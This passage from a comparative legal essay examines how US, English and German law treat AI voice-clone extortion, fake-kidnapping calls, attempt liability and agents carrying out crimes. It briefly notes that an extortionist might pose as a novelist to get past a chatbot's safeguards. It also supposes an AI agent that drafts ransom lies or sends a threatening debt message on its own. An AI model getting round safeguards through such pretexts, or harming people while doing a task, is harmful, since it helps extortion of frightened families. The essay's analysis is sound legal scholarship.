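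Prosecutors also use § 875(a) when someone is actually missing. In January 2026, a New Orleans woman was sentenced to 42 months for making a ransom demand after her co-defendants had kidnapped and bound a victim (Justice Department, *New Orleans Resident Sentenced for Making Ransom Demand*, 2026). The next month, the FBI arrested Derrick Callella, a Californian who had contacted the family of Nancy Guthrie, a missing Arizona woman, although he had nothing to do with her disappearance. The original charges against him included making an interstate ransom demand (Justice Department, *California Man Charged with Transmitting a Demand for Ransom*, 2026).

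No court decided whether Callella's messages were a ransom demand. In July he pleaded guilty to two counts of harassment using a telecommunications device. He admitted calling the family and texting them about a bitcoin transfer when he knew that someone had already demanded a ransom (Justice Department, *California Man Pleads Guilty to Harassment in Connection with Ransom Demand*, 2026). He was sentenced to five years' probation, according to ABC15's *Man sentenced to 5 years probation for Nancy Guthrie ransom hoax*. *Nancy Guthrie Case* (Ray, 2026) dates the sentencing to August 31.

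AI helps callers make their threats more convincing. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025) warns that criminals alter photos from social media and send them to relatives as proof that they are holding someone. Such a picture is also evidence against the sender, who would struggle to persuade a jury that he was joking after preparing false proof of a kidnapping.

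### Wire fraud

For wire fraud, prosecutors must prove a scheme to get money or property by deception, an intent to defraud, and an interstate communication sent to carry out the scheme. The lie must also be material, meaning it could influence the person who hears it. The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that prosecutors need not show that the victim relied on the lie or lost anything. The man in Case 1 would still be guilty even if the mother had recognised the fake at once.

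Threats alone are not fraud. In *Fasulo v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court threw out a conviction for conspiring to commit mail fraud because the plan was to get money by threatening to kill people rather than by deceiving them. A kidnapper who sends a truthful ransom note therefore commits extortion without fraud. The man in Case 1 has no hostage, but he still commits extortion, and he also commits fraud because his threat depends on a lie about the daughter.

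Wire fraud can also be complete before anyone calls the victim. The communication must help carry out the plan, but it does not need to contain the lie or reach the intended victim. If the man in Case 1 uploaded the daughter's recordings to a cloning service in another state, a prosecutor could argue that he committed wire fraud at that moment.

The same argument could apply to the man's instruction to his agent in Case 2. If that instruction crossed a state line, it was an interstate communication sent to carry out a fraud, even though the provider stopped the agent before it called. The defence would say he was still preparing the scheme, and the Supreme Court has thrown out mail fraud convictions where the mailings did nothing to advance the fraud. The prosecution seems to have the better argument, because this instruction started the plan. If a court agreed, it could convict him of the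 full offence without deciding whether he had come close enough to success for an attempt.

A payment does make some further charges possible. In November 2026 David Anthony Sanchez of Florida received 47 months in prison for impersonating the streamer N3ON, according to the Justice Department's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). He set up accounts in N3ON's name and sent the organisers of a cryptocurrency project an AI-generated recording of the streamer's voice agreeing to promote it. The organisers transferred about $260,000. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and to aggravated identity theft, the crime of using another person's identity while committing certain felonies. The man in Case 1 received no money, so there are no proceeds to support a money laundering charge.

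### When the prosecution needs a payment

The Hobbs Act defines extortion as obtaining property from someone with their consent, where the offender gets that consent through wrongful force, violence or fear. (A second form covers officials who misuse their position.) A victim who pays a ransom consents in this sense because they choose to pay, although only because the alternative is worse. In *Scheidler v. National Organization for Women* (2003), the Supreme Court held that anti-abortion protesters who had disrupted clinics and interfered with their business had not committed extortion, because "obtaining" property requires acquiring it and the protesters had not acquired any of the clinics' property.

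A refusal to pay therefore reduces Hobbs Act extortion to an attempt. Prosecutors lose little, since the same section punishes attempts with the same 20-year maximum. It also covers anyone who threatens violence as part of a plan to commit extortion. In Case 1, prosecutors would have more trouble proving the effect on commerce. Courts find that effect easily when the victim is a business but are more reluctant when a private person would be paying out of her savings.

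A pending case in Ohio shows how these rules might apply to someone who received both real and fake payments. WLIO (2026), a local broadcaster, reports that investigators accuse Crystal Cisco of using her relationship with a family's adult daughter to invent a story about a sex video. She allegedly said the video would come out unless the family paid, and AI-generated images allegedly supported the story. The family allegedly paid more than $80,000, then contacted the sheriff's office because of further demands. The office set up a sting with the FBI, and officers say they recorded Cisco accepting fake money.

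The FBI arrested her on May 4, 2026. According to the radio station WOWO (2026), the charges are wire fraud, extortion, receiving the proceeds of extortion and interstate communications with intent to extort, although the sheriff's office described them as charges she "potentially faces". The case was still active when these reports appeared, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

If the allegations are true, the earlier payments would satisfy the Hobbs Act's requirement that the offender obtain property. The exchange of sham money alone might be only an attempt, because the family were cooperating with the police by then and may no longer have been acting out of fear. That distinction would not matter under § 875(d), where each demand is a complete offence once the offender sends it across state lines with intent to extort. If courts follow the reasoning in *Cooper*, it also should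 not matter that the video was invented.

### Demands for something other than money

Joshua Stilman of Commerce Township, Michigan, wanted the attention of a social media influencer with nearly 100,000 Instagram followers. He used public pictures of her to make AI-generated nude images and sent them to her from an account called FriendBlender. When she stopped replying he wrote, "I really don't want to resort to posting things online." The woman told the FBI that she had removed her address from her website and started carrying a weapon, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Oakland County man accused of threatening social media influencer* (2025).

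Prosecutors first charged Stilman with cyberstalking and an interstate threat to extort. On January 27, 2026, he pleaded guilty to one count of cyberstalking. The Justice Department's *Commerce Township man pleads guilty to using AI-generated pornography* (2026) describes his threat to release the images to the victim's followers if she did not keep responding to him, and gives May 21, 2026, as the sentencing date. The plea leaves open whether her replies were a "thing of value", as an extortion conviction would have required.

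Courts have read that phrase broadly. In *United States v. Petrovic* (2012), the Eighth Circuit upheld the § 875(d) extortion conviction of a man who used intimate images to pressure a woman who had left him into continuing their sexual relationship. Cooper, the radio hoaxer, wanted airtime. However, a 1939 Senate report quoted in *Heller* described extortion under the earlier law as the victim giving up something of value and the offender taking it. That fits airtime, which has a market price, better than an Instagram reply. But Stilman wanted sexual conversation that the woman did not want to give, and he tried to get it by threatening her reputation. That is close enough to *Petrovic* that an extortion charge would have been reasonable.

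The plea was to the charge with the higher maximum sentence. Cyberstalking carries up to five years, compared with two for extortion under § 875(d). It also focuses on harassment and its effects on the victim, so prosecutors did not need to put a value on her replies. The Hobbs Act would have been a poor fit because the Supreme Court held in *Sekhar v. United States* (2013) that the property must be something the victim could transfer to someone else. English blackmail would also be difficult to prove on these facts, because the gain or loss must be in money or other property.

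### Blackmail and fraud in England

Section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 makes it blackmail to make an unwarranted demand with menaces, with a view to gain or with intent to cause someone loss. Menaces include threats of violence and of anything else unpleasant enough that an ordinary person might give in. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that he has reasonable grounds for it and that menaces are a proper way to back it up. The second belief would matter in Case 3, where the debt is genuine, because nobody who knows that it is a crime to threaten violence can believe it is a proper way to collect a debt. The prosecution would still need to find a person who made the demand.

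A threat can be blackmail even if someone other than the speaker would carry it out. Someone who poses as a go-between and tells a mother that a gang will hurt her daughter unless she pays him can therefore be guilty. A caller who merely offers to help, as Heller did, has probably committed only fraud.

In *Treacy v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1971), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that a blackmailer who posts a demand makes it when he posts it. Treacy had posted a letter on the Isle of Wight to a woman in West Germany, demanding money with menaces. He argued that he had not made the demand until she read it, which would have placed the crime outside England. Under the court's reasoning, an extortionate email or voice message would be blackmail as soon as the offender sends it, even if a spam filter catches it. This leaves very little room for attempted blackmail, although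 an unsent draft is still not a demand. The Criminal Justice Act 1993 later covered the reverse situation, letting English courts try blackmail where a demand comes into the country from abroad.

A fake kidnapper in England also commits fraud under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006. The offence requires the speaker to know that his statement is, or might be, untrue or misleading. A man who tries to get money from a mother by falsely claiming to have her daughter knows that his claim is untrue.

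The offence can also cover lies told to machines. Judges had long understood deception as making a person believe something false, so cases where a fraudster dealt only with a computer were difficult. Section 2(5) now treats a statement as made if someone submits it to a system designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, with or without human involvement. A man can therefore commit fraud by playing a cloned voice to a bank's automated identity check, even if no employee hears it. He can also do so with a fake ransom call that reaches an AI assistant screening the mother's calls.

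The machine rule helps a prosecutor less in Case 2. The man submitted words to a system designed to respond to communications, but he told the agent truthfully what he wanted, so his instruction was not a false statement. The agent drafted the lie but never submitted it to anyone. English fraud by false representation probably begins later than American wire fraud, for which the instruction itself may be enough.

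### The answer in Case 1

The man in Case 1 has committed a complete crime in both countries. If his call crossed a state or national border, he is guilty in the United States of extortion under § 875(b) and of wire fraud. A charge under § 875(a) is doubtful, because nobody was in captivity. If he called from the same state, Florida would treat the threat as a complete offence and California as attempted extortion. In England he is guilty of blackmail and of fraud by false representation. None of these charges requires proof that he used AI, or that the cloned voice fooled the mother.

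A judge may still give him a lighter sentence because the mother lost no money, but the reduction may be limited. For extortion by threat of injury, the federal sentencing guidelines use the amount demanded when it is greater than the victim's loss, so the relevant figure here is $10,000.

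## When does preparing an AI impersonation become an attempt?

The man in Case 1 completed his crime by making the demand. Suppose instead that the police had searched his laptop an hour before the call and found recordings of the daughter, a clone of her voice, a script ending with a demand for $10,000, and the mother's phone number. Whether he had already attempted a crime would depend on where he lived, because legal systems disagree about how much preparation counts as an attempt.

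### The tests

English judges spent more than a century working out when preparation becomes an attempt before Parliament set a test in statute. *The King v Sean Farrell and Ciaran Maguire* (2025), a Crown Court case from Northern Ireland, traces that history. The strictest judges required the defendant to have done the last act that depended on him. In *R v Eagleton*, a case from the 1850s, a baker had supplied underweight loaves to the poor and claimed credit for full ones. The court held that this was an attempt to obtain money because he had nothing left to do, and added that it would have decided differently if he had still needed to hand in his vouchers. In 1978 Lord Diplock wrote that an offender must have "crossed the Rubicon and burnt his boats". The defendant in that case, the member of parliament John Stonehouse, had faked his own drowning so that his wife could claim on his life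 insurance.

Other English judges preferred a looser definition by the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, who described an attempt as part of a series of acts that would amount to the crime if nobody interrupted it. He did not explain when the series starts. Many American courts asked how close the defendant had come to success. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), New York's highest court reversed a conviction for attempted robbery because the gang had driven around looking for a man carrying a payroll but never found him. New York courts still require a defendant to come dangerously near to completing the crime.

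*§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, a textbook chapter, describes the Code as shifting attention from what remains to be done to what the person has already done. Under § 5.01, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, a person commits an attempt by purposely taking "a substantial step in a course of conduct planned to culminate in" the crime. The step must be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". If it is, a judge may not rule certain conduct insufficient as a matter of law, including searching for the intended victim, scouting the planned location, and possessing materials that are specially designed for the crime or have no lawful use in the circumstances. New Hampshire has enacted a short version of the test in *629:1 Attempt*, and federal courts use a similar test.

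In England and Wales, section 1 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 applies to anyone who intends to commit an offence and does an act "more than merely preparatory to the commission of the offence". It covers the more serious offences, including blackmail and fraud. The judge decides whether a jury could reasonably find that the defendant went that far, and the jury decides whether he did.

In German law, whether preparation has become an attempt depends on how soon the crime would follow. Section 22 of the criminal code, as translated in the University of Nottingham's *Attempt*, requires "steps which will immediately lead to the completion of the offence" as the offender envisages it. A court therefore starts from the offender's plan and asks whether anything important still had to happen. Attempts at felonies are always punishable, but attempts at lesser offences are punishable only where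 the code provides for it, as it does for extortion and fraud. Extortion requires the victim to suffer a financial loss, so a failed ransom call is only an attempt.

### Where English courts draw the line

The words "more than merely preparatory" give judges little guidance, and the leading cases depend on small differences of fact. In *R v Gullefer* (1990), a man had bet £18 on a greyhound that was losing. He climbed onto the fence and waved his arms to distract the dogs, hoping that the stewards would declare "no race" and the bookmaker would have to refund him. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted theft. Lord Lane wrote that an attempt begins when the defendant "embarks upon the crime proper", and Gullefer was still only preparing to take the bookmaker's money.

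In *R v Jones* (1990), the defendant climbed into his victim's car and pointed a loaded sawn-off shotgun at him before the victim disarmed him. His lawyer argued that he still had to remove the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it. The court upheld the conviction for attempted murder because a jury could find that pointing the gun went beyond preparation, unlike buying it, shortening it and putting on a disguise.

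Police arrested Tony Campbell a yard from the door of a post office. He had an imitation gun and a threatening note for the cashier, and he admitted that he had planned a robbery. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery in 1991 because he had not reached the place where he could commit the crime. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man entered a school with a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape, and apparently waited in a lavatory cubicle. The court accepted that his intention was clear but held that he had not attempted to imprison a pupil, because he had not approached one. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Inchoate offences*, takes from *Geddes* the question of whether a defendant actually tried to commit the crime or only got ready to.

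The High Court took an equally narrow view in *Mason v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2009). Liam Mason had been drinking and was opening the door of his Land Rover when, by his account, a man with a knife took the keys and drove off. Mason reported the robbery, smelled of alcohol at the police station, and admitted that he had meant to drive home. The court held that opening a car door could not be an attempt to drive, although turning on the engine would have been.

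Under these decisions, the police may have to let a robber reach the counter to be sure of a conviction for attempt. In 2007 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, suggested a separate offence of criminal preparation to cover the last stages before an attempt. It dropped the idea after consultation. The government accepted the recommendations the Commission made in 2009 but, according to the Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts*, will not implement them.

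Judges in Northern Ireland, where the statutory wording is the same, have been more willing to find an attempt. In *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (2011), Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal upheld the attempted murder convictions of a man who lit a fuse in the entrance hall of Parliament Buildings, planning to use the panic to reach two politicians about 40 metres away. In the 2025 case, a man crouched under a police officer's family car with a bomb that he had neither attached nor armed. The Crown Court in Northern Ireland held that he had gone beyond preparation, and described *Geddes* and *Mason* as narrow and arguably inconsistent with recent decisions. English courts need not follow that ruling, but it rests largely on English cases.

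One of them, *R v MS* (2021), is especially helpful for crimes committed by phone. The Court of Appeal explained that physical distance matters a great deal when a man plans to stab someone, but much less when a parent plans to take a child abroad, because the parent may begin to do so far from any port. A telephone extortionist can commit the crime from home in another country, so it doesn't help to ask, as the court did in *Campbell*, whether he has reached the scene. *Mason* is a closer comparison, since opening the phone's keypad resembles opening the car door, and placing the call resembles starting the engine.

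### What a person must intend

The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of criminal damage, which a person can commit recklessly but can attempt only if he means to damage something. For other parts of an offence, recklessness can be enough. In a 1992 reference to the Court of Appeal about attempted aggravated arson, the prosecution had to prove intent to cause damage by fire, but only recklessness about whether the fire would endanger life.

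The Court of Appeal took a stricter line in *R v Pace and Rogers* (2014). Undercover officers had sold two scrap dealers metal that was not stolen, though the dealers suspected it was. Suspicion would have been enough for the completed money laundering offence, but the court quashed their convictions for attempting it, holding that an attempt requires intent as to every element of the offence. These decisions are hard to reconcile, which matters for section 181 of the Online Safety Act, under which a sender can be guilty if he is reckless about causing fear. Suppose a man tries to post a violent deepfake of his neighbour, knowing that she may take it as a threat but not wanting her to, and the platform blocks the upload. He might be guilty of an attempt on the reasoning in the arson case, but probably not on the reasoning in *Pace*.

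American law makes a similar distinction. Under § 5.01, a person must act purposely, and if the crime requires a result, he must want that result or believe it will follow. For surrounding circumstances, however, he needs only the mental state that the completed crime requires. None of this would help a prosecutor in Case 3 if a filter had caught the agent's message to the debtor. Nobody at the firm was trying to threaten him, so nobody there would have committed an attempt.

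### Attempting a threat without making one

Congress has never passed a general attempt statute, so a federal prosecutor must check whether each offence covers attempts. Section 1349 of the federal criminal code covers attempted wire fraud and carries the same penalties as the completed crime. The Hobbs Act covers attempted extortion in its own text. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, also has its own attempt provision, which would apply to a man who tried to get into someone's bank account with a cloned voice. Section 875 has no attempt provision, so a caller who has not yet transmitted his threat has committed no crime under it, however much he has prepared.

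That gap matters less than it might, because a person can attempt robbery, another threat-based crime, without uttering the threat. Justin Taylor took part in a failed robbery in which his accomplice shot a man, and he pleaded guilty to using a firearm in connection with a "crime of violence". In *United States v. Taylor* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that attempted Hobbs Act robbery is not a crime of violence under the definition that applied, because a prosecutor can prove it without proving that the defendant used force, attempted to use it or threatened to.

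Justice Gorsuch illustrated the point with a hypothetical robber called Adam, who studies a shop's security, buys a ski mask, recruits his brother as a driver and writes a note for the cashier that reads "Your money or your life". The note is a bluff. A friend tips off the police, who arrest Adam as he walks through the door. The Court saw little question that prosecutors could convict him of attempted robbery, although he had not threatened anyone.

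If the police arrest an extortionist with a cloned voice ready to play and his finger over the call button, he is in much the same position as Adam. He also means to bluff someone out of money and has prepared the threat without delivering it. The Hobbs Act covers attempted robbery and attempted extortion in the same sentence. The comparison has limits, because the justices said they were not defining a substantial step, and a prosecutor would still have to prove an effect on commerce. Attempted wire fraud doesn't require proof of that effect, but it does require a planned lie, so it would not fit a man who really meant to hurt the daughter.

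Adam's arrest also closely resembles Campbell's. Both men carried a threatening note and meant to rob the person behind the counter, but Adam had gone inside, while Campbell was still a yard from the door. Under the *Model Penal Code*, Campbell would probably have been guilty of attempt anyway, because he had scouted the post office and was standing outside it with an imitation gun.

### From the first recording to the call

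The table applies each test to a man who works alone and plans from the start to make the call himself. It assumes that the prosecution can prove his plan. The answers are predictions, since few courts have ruled on any of these steps.

| Step | Last act | Dangerously near success | Substantial step | More than merely preparatory | German section 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting voice recordings | No | No | Unlikely | No | No |
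| Making the clone | No | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Writing the script | No | No | Probably | No | No |
| Choosing the victim | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Scheduling the call | No | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Dialling | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| **Liability begins** | With the demand | At dialling | Around the script | At dialling | At dialling |

The *Model Penal Code* treats conduct as an attempt at an earlier stage than the other tests do, because its drafters cared about what the conduct shows of a person's purpose. Recordings of a young woman's voice show very little, and people clone voices for films, jokes and grieving relatives. A clone tuned to sob and beg is harder to explain innocently, and a ransom script to go with it is harder still. When the man looks up the mother's number, he is searching for his victim, which is on the Code's list of conduct that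 can be enough for an attempt. A jury could still acquit him, since the list only prevents a judge from dismissing the case on the ground that such conduct can never be enough.

Under the last-act test, a telephone extortionist would hardly ever be guilty of an attempt before he had committed the full offence, because his last act is to speak or play the demand, and that completes the crime under § 875(b) or the English law of blackmail. An English court today would probably find an attempt earlier. According to a summary of *Christopher John Moore v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2010) by LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, the High Court suggested that conduct is an attempt if, as a matter of common sense, it is close enough to the final act to be part of carrying out the plan. Calling the mother fits that description, but writing "ring at nine" in a diary does not.

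Scheduling the call looks very different if a computer will place it. Suppose the man sets a simple program to dial at nine the next morning and play a recorded demand. Like a bomber who has set the timer, he has nothing left to do, and even the judges in *Eagleton* might have convicted him. An English court today probably would. German courts would ask whether he had let events out of his control or put the victim in immediate danger, and he could argue that he had done neither while he could still cancel the call. This program makes no choices between the man's instruction and the crime, unlike the agent in Case 2, which makes a great many.

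Attempt may also matter less in a federal case than the table suggests, because uploading the recordings to an out-of-state cloning service may already be a completed wire fraud.

### Calls that could never have worked

Pyare Shivpuri agreed to collect a suitcase and pass on packages he thought contained heroin or cannabis. The powder was snuff or something equally harmless, and he argued that he could not have attempted a drug offence when there were no drugs. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld his convictions and overruled its own decision from a year earlier. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 expressly allows a conviction where the facts make the crime impossible, and it judges the defendant's intention as if the facts had been what he believed. The *Model Penal Code* takes the same approach, and according to the New Jersey courts' model jury instruction on *Attempt*, the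 state's statute rejects the defence of impossibility outright.

So if an extortionist calls a number that the mother gave up years ago and the line is dead, he has probably not transmitted a threat under § 875, but he has still attempted wire fraud, and in England he has attempted blackmail.

If a police officer answers and pretends to be the mother, prosecutors do not need the law of attempt. The man has sent a threat and demanded money, and neither § 875(b) nor section 21 of the Theft Act requires him to frighten the intended victim. Decoys matter more when the offence depends on who the victim is. As Albion Chambers' *Crime team bulletin* describes, English prosecutors charge attempts against people who send sexual messages to decoys, because no real child was involved.

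The listener may also be a machine. In 2024 the phone company O2 introduced Daisy, a chatbot with an elderly woman's voice, to waste scam callers' time. A man who plays the cloned sobbing to such a system frightens nobody, but he believes that a mother is listening, and under the English statute and the Code the court would judge him on that belief. In England he may even have completed the offence of fraud by false representation, because it can take place through a machine.

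The rule does not cover acts that are crimes only in the defendant's mind. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of a man who imports snuff in the mistaken belief that doing so is illegal. He has not attempted a crime. In Germany, section 23 also allows the court to reduce the sentence or impose none if gross ignorance kept the defendant from seeing that his plan could not possibly succeed. That might help a man who reads his ransom demand into a toy telephone, believing it works, but it would not help someone who dials the wrong number.

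### Changing one's mind

If the man dials, hears the mother say hello and hangs up in shame, he has attempted a crime under most of the tests in the table. In England, the Crown Prosecution Service advises that withdrawal is no defence once a defendant has passed the preparatory stage, although a judge can take it into account in sentencing. Federal appeals courts have mostly also rejected withdrawal as a defence once a defendant has taken a substantial step.

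Under § 5.01(4) of the *Model Penal Code*, he would have a defence if he gave up the crime completely and voluntarily. The Code defines both words narrowly. He does not act voluntarily if he hangs up because he hears a click on the line and suspects a recording, or because the mother turns out to be a police officer. His change of heart is not complete if he puts the call off until the weekend or moves on to another family. Section 24 of the German code also excuses an offender who voluntarily stops from punishment for the attempt, but not for any other crime he has committed during the attempt.

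Such a defence gives a man who is already guilty a reason to put the phone down. It also suits the Code's broader test, because the earlier an attempt begins, the more people are guilty who would have stopped on their own. The defence matters less in English law, since most people who lose their nerve do so before they dial. But someone who hangs up after the mother has heard her daughter's faked screams has already frightened her, and may have completed an offence that hanging up does not undo.

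### Prompts and chat logs

If a man who has cloned a woman's voice asks a chatbot for a script in which a kidnapped daughter begs her mother to pay, the request is evidence of what he meant to do with the clone. Such evidence is most valuable under the substantial-step test, because it can make ambiguous conduct incriminating. The Second Circuit has asked whether a reasonable observer who saw the defendant's conduct in context could conclude beyond a reasonable doubt that he was carrying out a criminal plan, and a prompt supplies a great deal of that context.

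In England, a defendant who fully confesses his intent may still not be guilty of an attempt. Campbell and Mason both admitted what they had intended, but won their appeals because they had not done enough. In a New Zealand case quoted in a textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018), the court said that clear proof of intent does not turn preparation into an attempt, although it makes an act easier to classify. An English prosecutor could use the man's chat history to prove why he dialled, but could not rely on it alone if he had never dialled.

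American prosecutors already rely on this kind of evidence. In October 2025 they charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. According to the supporting affidavit, he asked ChatGPT for an image of a burning forest months before the fire, and soon after it began he asked whether a person is at fault if his cigarettes start a fire. Investigators thought he was trying to create an innocent explanation. The image is much weaker evidence than the question, because many people ask for pictures of disasters and very few of them commit arson.

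Defendants may also struggle to keep such records from a jury. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude about his defence were not privileged, even though he later gave them to his lawyers. Claude was not a lawyer, and its provider's terms gave the defendant little reason to expect confidentiality.

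A novelist, a fraud investigator and an extortionist might all ask a chatbot for the same script, and the extortionist might claim to be a novelist to get past its safeguards. Courts can test such a claim against what the person did. Michael Stone told the judge that his raid on Parliament Buildings had been performance art. He said he had taped over the fuses, but experts found them ready to light, and he had posted letters to journalists announcing that he meant to kill. A defendant who says his ransom script was for a novel will also be hard to believe if the script contains a real woman's name and her mother's phone number.

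### Offences that punish preparation

In England, the man with the laptop has probably not committed an attempt, but he has committed an offence under section 6 of the Fraud Act 2006. That section prohibits possessing or controlling any article for use in fraud, with a maximum sentence of five years. Section 7 carries up to ten years for making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an article, either knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud or intending that someone use it for fraud. Under section 8, an article can be a computer program or electronic data. The voice clone and the script both qualify because his fake kidnapping would be a fraud as well as blackmail.

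These offences cover the early rows of the table. A man who downloads the daughter's videos to clone her voice for the call arguably violates section 6 before he has made anything. Prosecutors must show that he intended someone to use the material for fraud, but they do not need to identify a victim or a date. England therefore combines a narrow law of attempt with possession offences that apply earlier than the *Model Penal Code* would.

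Parliament has done the same elsewhere when it thought an attempt charge would come too late. In a judgment published by The National Archives, the court described section 14 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which covers arranging a sexual offence against a child, as wider than attempt and aimed at preparatory steps. American law relies less on such offences, because possessing specially designed materials can already be a substantial step. Federal law punishes possession of certain equipment for making false identity documents and payment cards, but it has no general equivalent of section 6.

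Critics object that these offences apply too early. Almost anything can be an article for use in fraud, including a phone or a sheet of paper, so guilt may depend entirely on what a jury thinks the owner intended. The offence is complete as soon as the owner has both the article and the intention, so deleting the file the next morning does not remove liability. Someone who makes a voice clone in anger, listens to it once and feels ashamed has harmed no one, and might never have made the call.

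The best argument for liability before the call is that police can rarely catch a telephone extortionist between dialling and making the demand. If liability began only at dialling, they would almost always arrive after a parent had heard what sounded like her child screaming. A voice clone can also be reused and sold to many callers. These are good reasons to punish someone who has a clone, a ransom script and a phone number, since each item helps show what the others are for. They are much weaker reasons to punish someone who has only a folder of recordings and a few ugly messages, because a jury would have to infer both the plan and the will to carry it out.

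Supply is a harder case, because voice cloning has many lawful uses and any company that sells it knows that some customers will misuse it. The company is guilty under section 7 only if its product is designed or adapted for fraud, or if it intends someone to use the product that way, so knowing that some customers will misuse it is not enough. A seller who removes the consent check from a cloning tool and advertises it on a forum for scammers would find it much harder to claim that the tool was just a general-purpose product.

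## Whose act is it when an agent carries out the steps?

In Case 2 the man types one instruction, and an autonomous agent gathers the recordings and writes the script. To convict him of most of the crimes he had in mind, a prosecutor must show that the agent's work counts as the man's own. Long before such software existed, judges developed the rule of innocent agency to deal with criminals who had others do their work. Under that rule, the law treats a person who commits a crime through someone not criminally responsible as having done the act himself.

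### Unwitting carriers and children sent to steal

In *R v Michael* (1840), an English mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison, called it medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse left it unused, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. *Innocent agency*, from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, explains that the innocent agency rule attributes the boy's act to the mother. She supplied the intention, so she was guilty of murder although neither the nurse nor the boy had committed a crime.

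*The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge 1990) begins with Fagin, the gang leader in *Oliver Twist*, who sends boys below the age of criminal responsibility to steal handkerchiefs. The law treats an adult who does this as the thief. Fagin also provokes Bill Sikes into killing Nancy, but this rule does not treat the killing as Fagin's own act, because Sikes is an adult who must answer for it himself. Fagin could be guilty only as someone who encouraged it.

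The distinction matters because an accomplice is guilty of helping with someone else's crime, and boys too young to be guilty have not committed one. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, disagreed with Alldridge's account and stressed that the rule makes the instigator the perpetrator. He also called for more attention to causation, which helps to explain why Sikes is different. English judges generally hold that another adult's free, deliberate and informed choice breaks the causal chain. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who then injected himself and died. A deceived nurse or a small boy does not make that kind of choice, so their acts do not break the chain.

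A person cannot commit some offences through someone else. For example, a bus conductor who waves the driver backwards into a pedestrian is not driving, so he does not commit a driving offence through the driver. But people have long sent threats and lies by messenger, so the rule fits extortion and fraud well.

### The wording of the statutes

The rule takes a different form in each system, and some versions fit an AI agent better than others.

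| Rule | Who or what carries out the act | Does an AI agent fit? |
|---|---|---|
| English common law | Someone too young to be guilty, insane or unaware of the facts | Doubtful, since the leading cases involve human beings |
| 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) | Anyone or anything, if the defendant "willfully causes an act to be done" | Yes |
| *Model Penal Code* § 2.06(2)(a) | "An innocent or irresponsible person" | Probably not |
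| German criminal code, section 25(1) | "Another", through whom the offender commits the offence | Doubtful |

The federal provision, § 2(b), is the easiest to apply. A defendant who willfully causes an act is punishable as a principal if the act would have been an offence had he or someone else performed it directly. The defendant must be a person, but the statute does not require another person to perform the act.

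Federal courts already read "causing" an act broadly in fraud cases. In *Pereira v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld the mail fraud conviction of a man who swindled his wife using a cheque that a bank then mailed for collection. He did not mail anything himself, but it was enough that he could reasonably foresee the mailing. On the same reasoning, the man in Case 2 causes the interstate messages that his agent sends while gathering recordings, even if he never thought about how the agent would get the recordings.

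The *Model Penal Code* is harder to apply because it defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or similar body. A judge in a state that copied this wording might refuse to call software an "innocent or irresponsible person". In England, the Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) proposed a statutory version of the rule that also required the intermediary to be a person, but Parliament did not enact it.

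Utah has legislated specifically for AI. Under section 76-2-107, in Utah Code's *Culpability Generally*, a person "may be found guilty of an offense" if he "commits the offense with the aid of a generative artificial intelligence" or "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes a generative artificial intelligence to commit the offense". The Utah Legislature enacted the section in 2024 through *S.B. 149*, and it took effect on May 1 of that year, according to StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes*.

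The part about AI assistance adds little, because a forger who uses AI is still a forger. The part about prompting is more useful, because Utah's ordinary rule, in Utah Code's *Criminal responsibility for direct commission of offense or for conduct of another*, covers someone who asks for or aids the conduct of "another person", which may not include a machine. But the new wording implies that an AI system can "commit the offense", although most offences in Utah require a mental state that the system may not have. A sensible court would take the phrase to mean carrying out the forbidden conduct. Section 2(b) avoids this problem because it requires only an act that would be criminal if the defendant did it.

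Under the neighbouring section on drones, a person can be guilty of an offence committed with a drone's help only if he controlled the drone at the time. The AI section has no such condition, so it would cover a person who starts an agent and leaves it to run unattended. A separate act, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 131*, lets judges treat the knowing use of substantial AI help as a reason for a heavier sentence.

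### The case for calling it a tool

A prosecutor may not need the doctrine of innocent agency. If an AI agent is only a tool, the person who uses it commits the crime directly, just as they would with a gun, even if they are elsewhere when it operates. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the defendant had rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage door. It shot a sixteen-year-old boy in the face while the defendant was out, and the California Supreme Court upheld his conviction for assault with a deadly weapon.

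English courts have treated computer programs in the same way. The defendant in *R v Thompson* (1984) worked for a bank in Kuwait and programmed its computer to move customers' money into his own accounts while he was on a plane to England. The judges discussed where he had obtained the money, and nobody seriously suggested that the computer had obtained it.

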